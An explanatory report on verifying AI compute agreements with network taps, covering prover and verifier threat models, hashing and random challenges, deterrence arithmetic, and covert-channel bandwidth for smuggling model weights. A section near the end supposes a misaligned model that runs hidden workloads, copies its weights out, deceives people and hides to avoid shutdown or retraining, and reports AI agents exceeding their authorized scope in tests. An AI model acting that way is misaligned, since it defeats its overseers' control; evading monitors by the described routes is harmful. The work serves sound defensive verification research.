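# Threat models for verifying AI compute use: which hidden workloads remain possible under different network tap placements

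## What does a verifier need to know, and what can a network tap show?

Verifying AI compute use means checking, from outside, what the chips in a data center compute. Suppose a state has signed an agreement under which its large data centers may run only AI models on an approved list. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists such a rule among its examples of what the United States and China might agree on, and would extend it to models that a developer uses only internally. The state declares one of these large data centers and promises that the chips there answer customers' requests with approved models and do nothing else. A rival state wants proof, but the operator refuses to share its customers' data or the models' weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained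 model and that a competitor could copy.

The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from computer security. The prover operates the monitored hardware and claims to follow the rules, and the verifier checks those claims. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, the prover can be a company or a government, and the verifier can be a government body or a third party. A declared workload is a computation that the prover has reported and must be able to account for. A covert workload is one that the prover runs on the monitored hardware and either doesn't report or reports falsely. Most workloads on AI chips are either training or inference. Training makes a model by running large amounts of data through the chips and adjusting the model's weights a little at each step, often for months. Inference uses the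 finished model to answer a prompt, without changing the weights. The answer is produced in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The promise in the example permits inference with approved models and rules out all training.

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the U.S. government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions made with AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

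Testing the public service from outside would not give the rival its proof. Baker and colleagues point out that such tests miss every non-public deployment, and a dishonest operator may recognize the test prompts and fake the answers. A verifier who knew how many operations the data center had performed, or what share of them was for training, would still know little about which model ran, so Cankaya wants evidence that identifies each workload.

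### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues break the verifier's task into four subgoals, and papers on network taps use the same labels. Subgoal 1A is to verify that the prover's declarations are accurate, which in the example means verifying that the answers came from the model named in the declaration. Subgoal 1B is to verify that the accurately declared workload complies with the rules. A prover might honestly declare a deployment and hope that the verifier overlooks a missing approval. Subgoal 2A is to verify that the declared data center has no undeclared use, such as training a new model on some of the chips. Subgoal 2B is to verify that the prover has no undeclared clusters, whether in a hidden building or spread across many small sites.

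If all four claims hold, no large-scale use of AI chips breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" as the computation that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, and they do not promise to catch anything much smaller.

A network tap is a device on a link that copies, hashes or samples the traffic passing through it. Taps serve subgoals 1A and 2A by letting the verifier compare recorded traffic with the declarations. Traffic that does not fit the declared workload suggests a false declaration, and traffic that no declaration explains suggests an undeclared workload. Taps supply only raw material for 1B, since deciding whether a model is safe enough to approve requires running evaluations on it. They do not help with 2B, because even a very good tap on a declared building's cables provides no evidence about an undeclared building. The verifier has to look for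 undeclared buildings by tracking chips from the factory onward, or through whistleblowers and intelligence services.

This limits how much any tap can add to a whole regime. Suppose a verifier would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden data center only one time in five. A rational cheater would build the hidden data center, so the regime would catch about one violation in five. Baker and colleagues call the least robust subgoal the "weak link" for this reason. They add that a prover could commit small violations under several subgoals at once, each below the threshold for "large-scale" but with a total above it. They suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall one.

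### What crosses each part of the network

What a tap can show depends on where it sits. Cankaya's April 2026 research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, maps the possible positions, which are easiest to follow outward from the chip.

Each AI chip has its own memory, which holds all or part of the model's weights. The chip reads the weights, combines them with the input and writes back intermediate results, all as tensors (arrays of numbers). These reads and writes don't travel over a network cable, so no network tap can record them. Monitoring them requires something built into the chip or placed right beside it.

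Each server in Cankaya's example installation holds eight chips. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so operators spread the weights over several, and the chips exchange activations, the intermediate results of each layer, for every token. Within a rack these connections usually run over copper, which is cheap at distances under three to five metres but harder to tap than optical fiber. A simple splitter can divide the light in a fiber and leave the original signal running, though weaker, while a copper tap has to read the electrical signal and send it on again. That requires the cooperation of switch or signal repeater manufacturers, and Cankaya expects a lead time of at least a year before anyone could manufacture such taps.

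A pod is several racks of tightly connected chips that the operator can treat as one unit. The example pod has 32 servers and 256 chips, enough to serve a large model by itself. Some of the chips process the prompt and send their KV cache to other chips, which generate the answer. The KV cache stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

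Two networks connect the chips and pods. The compute network carries tensors between chips. During training, these include gradients, which are the corrections to the weights that each group of chips calculates from its own share of the data. The groups have to combine their gradients before the next step can use them. The storage network connects the chips to the disks. It carries the datasets that a training run reads, the weights that a server loads before it can answer anyone, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model partway through training. Both networks carry east-west traffic, meaning traffic between machines inside the data center.

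The frontend network is slower and much easier for a verifier to read. It carries job schedules, training scripts and administrators' logins, as well as users' prompts and the model's answers. Much of this continues to the outside links, the few fibers that leave the building. Traffic between the data center and the outside world is called north-south traffic, and there is surprisingly little of it. Cankaya estimates that the 256-chip pod would produce about 385,000 tokens per second at full use. At 250 bytes per token, nearly all of which is packaging around the token's text, that is 0.77 gigabits per second, which an inexpensive network card can handle. A data center of 200,000 chips would produce about 600 gigabits per second. These figures are uncertain because they cover only customer traffic, and Cankaya raises the real mix of traffic at the edge of an AI data center as an open question.

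North-south traffic has to pass through every level of its network on the way out, so a verifier can catch it at the edge. East-west traffic can stay within the lower levels, where an edge tap misses it. A tap between racks records traffic between racks and everything bound for higher levels, but it misses whatever two chips in the same rack send each other. Edge taps would also be the cheapest by Cankaya's estimates, at less than 0.01% of the cost of the data center they monitor, compared with 0.3 to 0.5% for taps on the storage network and 0.2 to 1.5% for taps on the optical parts of the compute network. Those optical links carry so much traffic that he thinks only random sampling is practical. Some operators run storage and frontend traffic through shared switches, so the verifier has to make sure that every path it cares about has a tap.

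### From traffic to evidence

Cankaya's system overview follows a single inference request through a procedure meant to let recorded traffic serve as proof to a rival who is not allowed to read it. The overview assumes that the pod's only connection to the prover is the tapped one. Guards and inspections have to guarantee this.

The request enters the pod over the frontend link, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap captures both, along with everything else on the wire, as one stream of bytes, because its logic is too simple to separate one request from the next. It then hashes the stream piece by piece. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string. The same data always give the same string, changing one bit gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct other data that match. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. This step is the commitment, after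 which the prover cannot alter its record of what crossed the link without causing a mismatch. The verifier has still learned nothing about the content.

The prover also worries about the tap, because the verifier may have built it. A split in the fiber that carries the hashes therefore gives the prover an identical copy. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic and confirms that the tap is sending out nothing else. In Cankaya's earlier note, the tap also timestamped each hash. The later design drops the timestamps because their last digits could carry a hidden message, and both parties instead record when each hash arrives. The prover keeps the original data and writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which declared workload.

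Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must feed the matching data into a checking facility inside the prover's own data center. The facility has only a few controlled links to the outside. Computers trusted by each side first check the data against the hashes and the manifest. The facility then reruns the declared model on the recorded prompt and compares the result with the recorded answer. The machine that runs the model receives the input but not the claimed answer, so it cannot fake a match by copying it. If the checks pass, the facility releases little more than a confirmation.

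A challenge can fail in several ways, with different implications. If the prover cannot produce data that match the hash, it has failed outright. If the replay gives a different answer, the case needs investigation, because the cause may be a wrongly declared model or a technical fault. If the two sides' computers give different results, no result leaves the facility until someone finds out why. Exact agreement is hard to get even from an honest prover, since the same model can give slightly different numbers under different running conditions. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* therefore proposes a related design, which requires only that a permitted computation predict the recorded output well. The design treats whatever the computation fails to predict as room for smuggled data.

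Random challenges work because a verifier can often detect misreporting by checking only a small share of the records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier challenges *k* of them at random, the chance of challenging at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 3,200 challenges, which catch a prover who misreports one record in a thousand with 96% probability, however many records there are in total. The same number would catch a prover who misreports one record in a million only about 0.3% of the time. Raising that to 96% would take about 3.2 million challenges, which may be feasible if an automated system screens millions of workloads a day, as Cankaya expects in the overview. The formula also assumes that every false record fails its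 check when challenged.

All of this is still at the design stage. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway device that would both hash the traffic and remove hidden signals from it, but they write that their setup needs empirical validation. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot with taps and recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

### Why the threat model comes before the placement

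The sampling formula counts only records, and a tap records only the data that crosses it. A hidden workload that keeps its data on one side of the tap adds nothing to *p*, so no number of challenges will find it. The verifier therefore has to decide what it needs to detect before it chooses where to place the tap. It does this by defining a threat model, which specifies who might cheat, how and for what gain, and how much cheating would matter. The designs described here assume a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it expects to escape detection.

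For the promise in the opening example, the verifier might draw the boundary around each pod and tap only its frontend link. Cankaya considers this workable for inference, because the activations and the KV cache stay inside the pod while the tokens, which identify the workload, pass through the tap. A training run, however, usually spans many pods, so its gradients and checkpoints must either stay within a much larger boundary or pass through taps that can handle them. The verifier also cannot assume that a training run is too big for one pod, because Google uses "pod" for groups that can exceed 9,000 chips. Cankaya notes that with taps only on the links between such pods, an entire frontier training run could finish without sending traffic through a tap.

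In principle, a verifier needs to tap only the outside links. The prover has to send its instructions in and get its results out over them, so a verifier that could record and explain every bit crossing the edge would need no other taps. But Cankaya and colleagues concede that a tap at the edge does not directly prevent covert workloads and only prevents the prover from getting the results out. Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the result, which could range from a one-line answer to a military planner's question to a stolen copy of a large model.

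*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats which activities to verify, and how certain the verifier must be, as political decisions. An agreement that forbids only large new training runs can tolerate hidden workloads that would defeat a ban on certain uses of an approved model. As of April 2026, the technical part of the answer was also missing. Cankaya put a more rigorous threat model, stating which covert workloads remain possible under each tap placement, first on his list of open problems.

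## How is the adversary specified?

Cankaya's later system overview includes a first attempt at the missing threat model, which he calls under-developed and asks security experts to improve. A verifier could specify such a model in six parts: the forbidden thing the prover wants to do, the resources it can use, its control over hardware and software, the parties that collude with it, the physical conditions the verifier assumes, and the risk of detection the prover will accept.

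Other works specify several of these parts differently. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes flexHEG, an auditable processor that checks an AI chip's work against agreed rules from inside a protective enclosure. Its appendix on threat models describes a different adversary for each use of the device, such as a company under domestic regulation or a state under a treaty.

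### Aims, resources and accomplices

The prover's aim determines how small a violation the verifier has to find. Cankaya designs for the violation he considers hardest to detect, which is running an approved model for a banned purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. The model, the chips and the volume of traffic can all match the declaration, and only the content of the prompts and answers breaks the rules. He argues that a system that can detect this could also detect an unapproved model or covert training. He notes that this assumes the verifier reruns workloads to explain the recorded traffic. The argument therefore doesn't cover a training run whose data never cross a tap.

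Baker and colleagues instead start with a threshold of scale, thousands of chips over several months. This leaves out a single pod that answers forbidden questions, although they think that taps might make even small deployments of a frontier model verifiable. *Verification for International AI Governance* favors agreements about which models states may create, as easier to keep stable than agreements about use. A verifier of such an agreement could ignore the violation that Cankaya designs for. Cankaya sets no threshold. He asks readers how many covert training runs, and of what size, would defeat a treaty meant to slow AI development, and how much covert inference would do the same. Without an answer, a verifier who adopts his threat model knows what kind of cheating to look for but not how much to tolerate.

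For the adversary's resources, Cankaya assumes the worst case, a state with the world's most advanced offensive hacking capabilities. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a company evading domestic rules would probably rely on a few trusted employees, since any employee who knew might talk. However, dozens of people at Volkswagen helped rig cars to pass emissions tests. Petrie and Aarne also estimate that a state secretly breaking a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists, and that a state no longer hiding its violation could assign thousands.

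*Verification for International AI Governance* also assumes, pessimistically, that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given number of chips can do. Baker and colleagues likewise expect violations to become easier over time, and they doubt that any regime could keep a fixed capability out of reach forever. A threshold in a threat model therefore needs a date on which the parties will revise it.

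The prover owns and operates the monitored hardware, and may also have some control over the verification devices. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state subject to verification may help design and manufacture these devices, and could leave subtle weaknesses in them to exploit later. They consider such weaknesses very hard to rule out. Cankaya proposes that no digital component should need the trust of both sides. Each side relies on its own processors, and the two sides compare results. Baker and colleagues include security features inside the AI chips among their possible layers of verification, but acknowledge that untrusted suppliers make these features risky.

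Cankaya treats the prover as a government acting together with all its domestic companies. A cloud provider's logs then add nothing to the developer's own word, because both companies are part of the prover. Petrie and Aarne think a cloud provider could serve as a trusted intermediary in domestic regulation. Baker and colleagues allow for a company that cheats without its government's knowledge, and they suggest using reporting duties to distinguish this from cheating in which the government is complicit. A host government can usually spot a violation on its own territory sooner than a foreign verifier can, so its failure to report one would suggest complicity.

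### What the guards have to guarantee

A tap provides little evidence if the prover can run a second cable around it, so Cankaya lists the physical conditions his design needs, sorted by how closely someone has to watch them.

Guards and sensors continuously monitor who enters the data center, which devices they handle, how the taps are cabled, and the perimeter outside the building. They also watch for suspicious radio or sound emissions from the servers, which could carry data out without a cable. Inspectors check other things occasionally and at random, including the seals, the optical and other analog parts that both sides depend on, and whether each device comes from its supposed maker. Even after inspection, neither side trusts digital chips made or assembled outside its own country, or foreign software that it cannot check by mathematical proof.

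*Verification for International AI Governance* describes a similar arrangement in which inspectors do most of their work at the start. They return when the prover wants to replace equipment, when the verifier demands a special inspection, and at random times in between. Petrie and Aarne would rely more on a tamper-evident enclosure around each chip, which would reveal whether someone had opened or altered it and would need only random inspections. But *Verification for International AI Governance* considers tamper evidence very difficult to achieve against a state willing to spend heavily on defeating it. Cankaya doubts that physical monitoring will become unnecessary in the near future, if ever.

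This part of the threat model deserves the most suspicion. Cankaya says that most of his list rests on his own research and conversations with security experts, and he invites readers to dispute it. A state would also have to allow foreign guards or sensors into some of its most valuable buildings. If it refused, the evidence from even the best taps would lose most of its value.

### An adversary that fears detection

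The idea of a covert adversary comes from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) studies parties who want to compute something together without revealing their private data to one another. For example, two companies might want to find out which of them bid higher without disclosing either bid.

Cryptographers had mostly worked with two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the agreed procedure but studies the messages it receives for anything it wasn't supposed to learn. A malicious adversary may do anything. Protocols that guard only against semi-honest adversaries are efficient but give weak protection, and those that guard against malicious ones were often too inefficient to use. Aumann and Lindell place the covert adversary between the two. It is willing to cheat, but weighs the benefit against the risk of being caught. They think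 this describes many business, political and diplomatic settings, where an institution can't be relied on to behave honestly but can't risk a scandal either.

Their definition includes a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a party follows a strategy that would let it cheat successfully with probability *p*, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × *p*. Cheating means achieving something that would be impossible if a trusted outsider collected everyone's data, did the calculation and returned only the result. Under this definition, a cheater may well obtain the other side's secrets, and the honest parties have only a known chance of noticing.

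Accepting that chance makes protection much more efficient. In one of Aumann and Lindell's procedures, a party prepares several scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other party opens all but one to check them. A cheater escapes this check only if its one bad copy is the unopened one. With three copies and a second safeguard of similar size, ε is one half. With ten copies and a similarly enlarged safeguard, it is about nine tenths. Cankaya's random challenges work the same way, because the prover cannot know in advance which records the verifier will sample.

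Aumann and Lindell can prove a lower limit for ε from stated mathematical assumptions, but a verifier of AI data centers would have to estimate its chance of detection from the quality of guards, inspections, taps and reruns. That estimate could be badly wrong.

Petrie and Aarne point out that a state may decide to break its commitments openly, in which case detection would not deter it. A treaty that must hold even then requires devices that can disable the chips. Taps that only record traffic cannot do this, though the verifier would soon notice if the hashes stopped arriving.

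### When cheating does not pay

Cankaya summarizes deterrence as a comparison: the chance of detection times the cost of detection must exceed the expected gain. The comparison can be made exact. Let *q* be the probability that the verifier catches the violation, *G* the prover's gain if the violation stays hidden, and *L* its loss if the verifier catches it. In the strictest of Aumann and Lindell's definitions, a cheater who is detected gains nothing. The average value of cheating is then

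(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*.

Complying has a value of zero on this scale. Cheating does not pay when the expression is negative, which means that *qL* > (1 − *q*)*G*. Adding *qG* to both sides gives *q*(*G* + *L*) > *G*, and therefore

*q* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

Suppose that a government values an undetected training run at 10 units and expects to lose 40 to sanctions and other penalties if it is caught. The threshold for deterrence is a detection probability of 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. If the verifier has a 30% chance of catching the run, cheating is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 on average, so a government that reasons this way will comply even though the verifier would miss most such runs.

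If the prover instead keeps its gain after detection, cheating is worth *G* − *qL*, and deterrence requires *q* > *G*/*L*. Aumann and Lindell compare this to letting a bank robber keep the money. This assumption may be more realistic for some violations. A verifier who challenges records months later cannot take back an answer that a military planner has already used, or a copied model that has already left the facility. The table shows both thresholds for three cases.

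| Case | *G* | *L* | Detection needed if the cheater loses its gain | Detection needed if the cheater keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited gain, certain penalty | 10 | 40 | above 20% | above 25% |
| Decisive gain, certain penalty | 1,000 | 40 | above 96% | no probability is high enough |
| Limited gain, one-in-ten chance of the penalty | 10 | 4 | above 71% | no probability is high enough |

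The decisive case is the one that worries supporters of strict verification. If a government believes that one secret training run would give it a lasting military advantage, ordinary sanctions hardly enter the calculation, and the verifier needs near certainty. Past treaties fit this pattern to some extent. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, states took decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention because they first wanted a solution to the verification problem. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought that secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security seriously. (Petrie and Aarne cite the biological convention as a case where surprise inspections raised the cost of cheating, which is hard to square with this account.)

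In the last row, the penalty exists on paper but the prover doubts, with good reason, that anyone will impose it. Baker and colleagues list possible responses that include sanctions, export controls, withdrawal of security guarantees and even military attack, and they note that these harm both sides. The other parties may also disagree about what happened, especially if the prover can blame a technical fault. *Calling Out Cheaters* (2012), a follow-up to Aumann and Lindell's work, addresses a version of this problem. In the original model, an honest party that catches a cheater cannot convince a judge. The later procedure gives the honest party a certificate that it can publish, and nobody can forge a certificate against an innocent party. A smaller chance of detection should then be enough to deter cheating, because public exposure hurts the cheater more than being caught privately.

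Verifiers of AI compute don't have evidence this clear, because a failed challenge takes place in a checking facility inside the prover's data center and the underlying data must stay confidential. A third country would have to trust that facility or help run it before accepting the result as grounds for sanctions.

The formula also assumes that governments care only about the average outcome. In practice, *q* is the prover's own estimate of its chance of being caught, which may be too low. *q* also has to be the figure for the prover's best available route. In the example from the previous section, the verifier caught one hidden data center in five. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, cheating exactly breaks even at that rate, and better taps in the declared data centers would not raise the chance of catching a hidden one.

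A violation that takes months must evade every check during that time. If each day brings an independent 1% chance of detection, the chance of detection within 90 days is about 60%. This is why Cankaya considers covert adversaries far easier to defend against than open ones. A single failure exposes a covert adversary, while an open one can keep trying.

### The verifier as a second adversary

The prover's threat model treats the verifier as an adversary. Cankaya assumes that the verifier, like the prover, may be a government working with all its domestic companies, and that it wants to steal model weights, code and training data. Inspections would give the verifier a reason to install equipment where it could steal them.

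*Verification for International AI Governance* calls the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff. For example, Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The tradeoff is more severe the more secrets inspectors must see to confirm compliance. Network traffic in an AI data center is close to the worst case because the evidence of compliance is itself secret.

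Cankaya does not want confidential data to leave the facility, even in encrypted form. The verifier receives only hashes, and the prover may discard original data that it can reproduce exactly. The tap's logic is fixed when it is built, so the verifier cannot secretly reprogram it. The tap may read the addressing information wrapped around the data but never interprets the data itself, which leaves an attacker little to exploit. The sensors that detect radio or sound emissions can send the verifier an alarm but no measurements.

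Under these restrictions, the verifier cannot instruct the tap to search for gradients or to raise an alarm when a customer's prompt looks suspicious. The hashes don't reveal what type of data they cover, and they may split a file at any point. Cankaya notes that without further help, the verifier could only challenge stretches of traffic long enough to contain whole files. The prover's manifest solves this, but the verifier then depends on the suspected party to store and label the evidence, which is tolerable only because of the commitments.

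A malicious verifier could still try to get secrets out by hiding them among the hashes, but the prover's copy of the tap's output would expose this, even if the verifier fully controlled the tap. The verifier could also look for a physical leak through the building's boundary or recruit inspectors and guards. Cankaya suggests that the prover guard against recruitment by insisting on inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another.

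Sabotage is a concern as well as theft. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might design a verification device to shut down a rival's chips on a signal or to introduce errors that slow the rival's research. A passive splitter on a fiber offers little opportunity for this, because the original signal continues whether or not the tap works. A gateway that all traffic has to pass through would offer more. A verifier who asks for stronger control over the traffic should therefore expect the prover to demand stronger protection against the device.

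### Attacks rehearsed in secret

The covert adversary is supposed to hesitate because it can't be sure of success. A state with enough money could remove much of that uncertainty by building a replica of the whole verification system and practicing on it. Failed attempts on the replica would carry no penalty, and the state would attack the real system only with a method that had worked reliably in practice runs.

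Cankaya raises this objection against his own design. He replies that the attack must get through every layer of defense at once, each time the prover uses it. The prover would have to make the verifier's equipment produce false records that still look right when someone examines them later, because the verifier would notice missing hashes if a tap were simply silenced. The prover would also need a flaw that open testing had missed, in devices with little or no software. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends developing the equipment in public and paying outsiders large rewards for finding flaws, which would give defenders some of the same practice.

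The reply is only partly convincing, because rehearsal lets the prover estimate *q* better than the verifier can. Suppose the verifier believes it would catch a certain attack half the time, but the prover has beaten its replica in 99 of 100 trials. The prover's estimate of its chance of being caught is then closer to 1% than to 50%, and the 20% threshold from the example no longer protects anyone. Layers of defense also help less than they appear to if the prover can rehearse against all of them together.

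A replica doesn't let the prover practice against the verifier's future random choices, a surprise inspection, a foreign intelligence service or an engineer who decides to talk. Petrie and Aarne expect intelligence work and random inspections to constrain even a very capable state. Rehearsing also requires a building, equipment and possibly hundreds of specialists, all of which increase the risk of exposure. A cautious verifier would therefore base its estimate of *q* mainly on these sources of detection and give less weight to fixed devices that the prover can copy.

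### When the cheater is the model

Deterrence also requires that the cheater can suffer the penalty. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, might start its own computations in the data center of an operator who is trying to comply, or try to copy its weights to an outside server. Cankaya's threat model doesn't include this case, because its prover is a government together with its companies. Petrie and Aarne consider developers, states, outside thieves and rogue employees, but not the model itself. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left their authorized scope and broken into other organizations' systems during security tests.

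Sanctions against the host country would not directly harm such a model, so *L* in the formula may be close to zero, in which case the required detection probability approaches certainty. The model might still try to stay hidden to avoid being shut down or retrained by its operator, and it would then behave much like a covert adversary. But the verifier doesn't control that penalty and cannot reliably know how the model would weigh it.

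A treaty could hold the operator responsible for every undeclared workload, whoever started it. The operator would then have a strong reason to contain its models, and it is better placed to do so than the verifier because it can read traffic that the verifier sees only as hashes. This works only as well as the operator's own security, since a penalty does not help the operator find hidden activity. If the operator lets AI agents schedule jobs and write the manifests, it may be relying on the same system it needs to check.

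Detection does not depend on motive in the way that deterrence does. Aumann and Lindell's guarantee covers every adversary, including one that doesn't care about detection, and a tap hashes traffic the same way whether a person or a model caused it. Unlike a state, a model cannot replace a tap or run a new cable by itself, though it might persuade or deceive someone into doing so.

Taps could therefore help an honest operator discover that something is wrong. But random challenges days or months later are a poor defense against a model that needs to succeed only once, because it may have copied itself to an outside server before anyone finds the mismatch in the records. The operator and the verifier both need a boundary that stops such a transfer while it is happening, and a heavier penalty cannot make up for a weaker boundary.

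## How much data does a covert workload have to move?

A large model takes up about a terabyte (a trillion bytes), while the answer to a forbidden question may fit into a few hundred bytes. A boundary that lets data out so slowly that stealing the model would take centuries could still let the answer through in seconds.

Such different workloads can be compared using five quantities. Computation is the number of chips a workload needs and how long they run. Memory is the amount of data the chips must hold at once. Data in and data out cross the boundary around the chips, and traffic between chips is the data they exchange while they work. A tap on the outside links can record only data in and data out.

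### Six forbidden workloads

Large pretraining, the months-long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, requires a lot of memory, data and communication between chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated its needs for Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes (GB). Storing a gradient for every weight doubles that, and the chips also have to hold some other values. The model's training cluster processed about 2.6 million tokens a second, so a three-month run at that speed would read about 20 trillion tokens, or 40 terabytes (TB) at 2 bytes per token. Each pod of 128 chips would send and receive about 131 GB of gradients every second, but the gradients can stay inside the data center, and the finished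 model is less than 1 TB.

Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model with far less data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on two servers with two chips each, and measured 2 to 3 GB per second passing between the servers. The result can be much smaller than the model, because a method called LoRA trains only a small fraction of the weights. An operator that has the original model elsewhere would need to copy out only the trained part, which would be 1 GB if it came to 0.1% of a 1 TB model.

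In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating attempts, which is inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open how much traffic reinforcement learning causes, but the chips that generate the attempts periodically need updated weights. Sending a 1 TB model to a pod once an hour would average about 280 megabytes (MB) per second, and once a day about 12 MB per second.

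An operator who wants to serve an unapproved model first has to load it. Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per weight does not fit on a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, so even a small deployment needs more than one such server. Once the model is loaded, only prompts and answers have to move. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod of 128 chips would take in at most 85 kilobytes (KB) of prompts per second, or send out about 17 KB of answers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB per second for 72 chips. They assume newer hardware and a different model that together process up to 10,000 tokens per second on each chip, whereas Scher and Thiergart's estimate for answers implies about 60. On their own small cluster, Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured about 10 KB per second between the servers for text and up to 700 KB per second for images.

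Using an approved model for a banned purpose requires moving no more data than the model's declared service does. A 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer together come to 4 KB.

Stealing a model's weights takes almost no computation, but the whole model has to cross the boundary. A thief can compress it first, and Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that about 1 bit per weight is feasible if the thief can retrain the model afterwards to repair the damage. A 1 TB model with 16-bit weights would then shrink to about 60 GB.

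The table gives orders of magnitude for a model of about 1 TB. M marks a measured value and E an estimate.

| Workload | Computation | Memory | Data in | Data out | Traffic between servers or pods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pretraining | Thousands of chips for months (E) | Over 2 TB (E) | About 40 TB of text (E) | 1 TB (E) | 131 GB/s per pod (E) |
| Fine-tuning | Far less than pretraining (E) | Up to the same as pretraining (E) | Far less text than pretraining (E) | 1 GB to 1 TB (E) | 2–3 GB/s for a much smaller model (M) |
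| Reinforcement learning | Mostly inference (E) | 1 TB for each copy that generates attempts, more for training (E) | Tasks and scoring rules (E) | 1 GB to 1 TB (E) | 12–280 MB/s per pod (E) |
| Serving an unapproved model | One pod or less (E) | Over 1 TB (E) | 1 TB once, then up to 85 KB/s of prompts (E) | 17 KB/s to 1.4 MB/s per pod (E) | 10 KB/s for text, up to 700 KB/s for images, with smaller models (M) |
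| Approved model, banned purpose | As little as one answer (E) | Same as declared use (E) | A 2 KB prompt (E) | A 2 KB answer (E) | Same as declared use (E) |
| Removing weights | Almost none (E) | Little beyond the model itself (E) | A short command (E) | 1 TB, or 60 GB compressed (E) | At most one copy of the model (E) |

The measured values are all in the last column and come from four chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that production clusters may behave differently, and Scher and Thiergart found little public data on large inference clusters. Individual figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the main pattern would hold because the possible data out ranges from a couple of kilobytes to a terabyte, a factor of about 500 million.

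### From a program's bill to bits per second

Computer scientists recognized half a century ago that closing every path across a boundary may be impractical. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program might secretly pass the data to the program's owner. Unlike wrong answers, such a leak generally leaves the customer no evidence. Lampson called preventing these leaks the confinement problem.

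Lampson described three kinds of leak. A program can write data into storage that the program's owner reads later. It can also encode a message in a legitimate channel, such as the amounts on the bill for its services. Finally, it can use what he named a covert channel, one that nobody intended for communication. For example, a program that alternates between heavy and light work affects the speed of the whole computer, and another program can read a message from the changes.

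The term has broadened since then. In the verification of AI compute, a covert channel is any way to pass information across a monitored boundary without the monitor recognizing it. This includes hiding data in a model's ordinary answers, which Lampson would have counted as misuse of a legitimate channel. Covert bandwidth is the rate, in bits per second, at which covert channels can carry information across the boundary.

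Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine everything that the program puts into such channels. A customer who can calculate the correct bill from published prices will notice any other amount. Replay applies the same idea to AI, since the prover cannot hide a message in an answer that the verifier can recompute. Lampson expected that enforcing this on covert channels might be difficult, and he suggested limiting their capacity as an easier alternative for customers who can accept some leakage. Restricting the form of the bill, for instance, would reduce that leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it would be much harder. Even with noise, a program that has any effect on the system's performance can use a suitable code to send a message reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

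The US Department of Defense (1985) later set thresholds for covert bandwidth in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for computers that handle sensitive or classified information. It classed a covert bandwidth above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that rate, and a computer that leaked secrets as fast as a terminal displayed text could hardly be called secure. It considered rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings because reducing them further could slow the computer for legitimate users.

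For AI data centers, Cankaya considers it much more achievable to keep physical side channels, such as radio signals and power lines, below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. A verifier who accepted 1 kilobit per second (kbit/s) would be allowing ten times the rate that the Department of Defense called high. Whether that is too risky depends on what the prover could do with 1 kbit/s.

### What fits through a given rate

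At 2 bytes (16 bits) per token, a 1 kbit/s channel carries about 62 tokens per second, or 5.4 million per day. A 1 TB model is 8 trillion bits, so sending it out of the data center at that rate would take 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years. The table repeats the calculation for other rates. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could hide data in its answers at the highest of these rates, 40 megabits per second (Mbit/s), if replays tolerate small numerical differences.

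| Covert bandwidth | Tokens per day | Time for a 1 TB model | Time for the model at 1 bit per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s | 5,400 | 250,000 years | 16,000 years |
| 100 bit/s | 540,000 | 2,500 years | 160 years |
| 1 kbit/s | 5.4 million | 250 years | 16 years |
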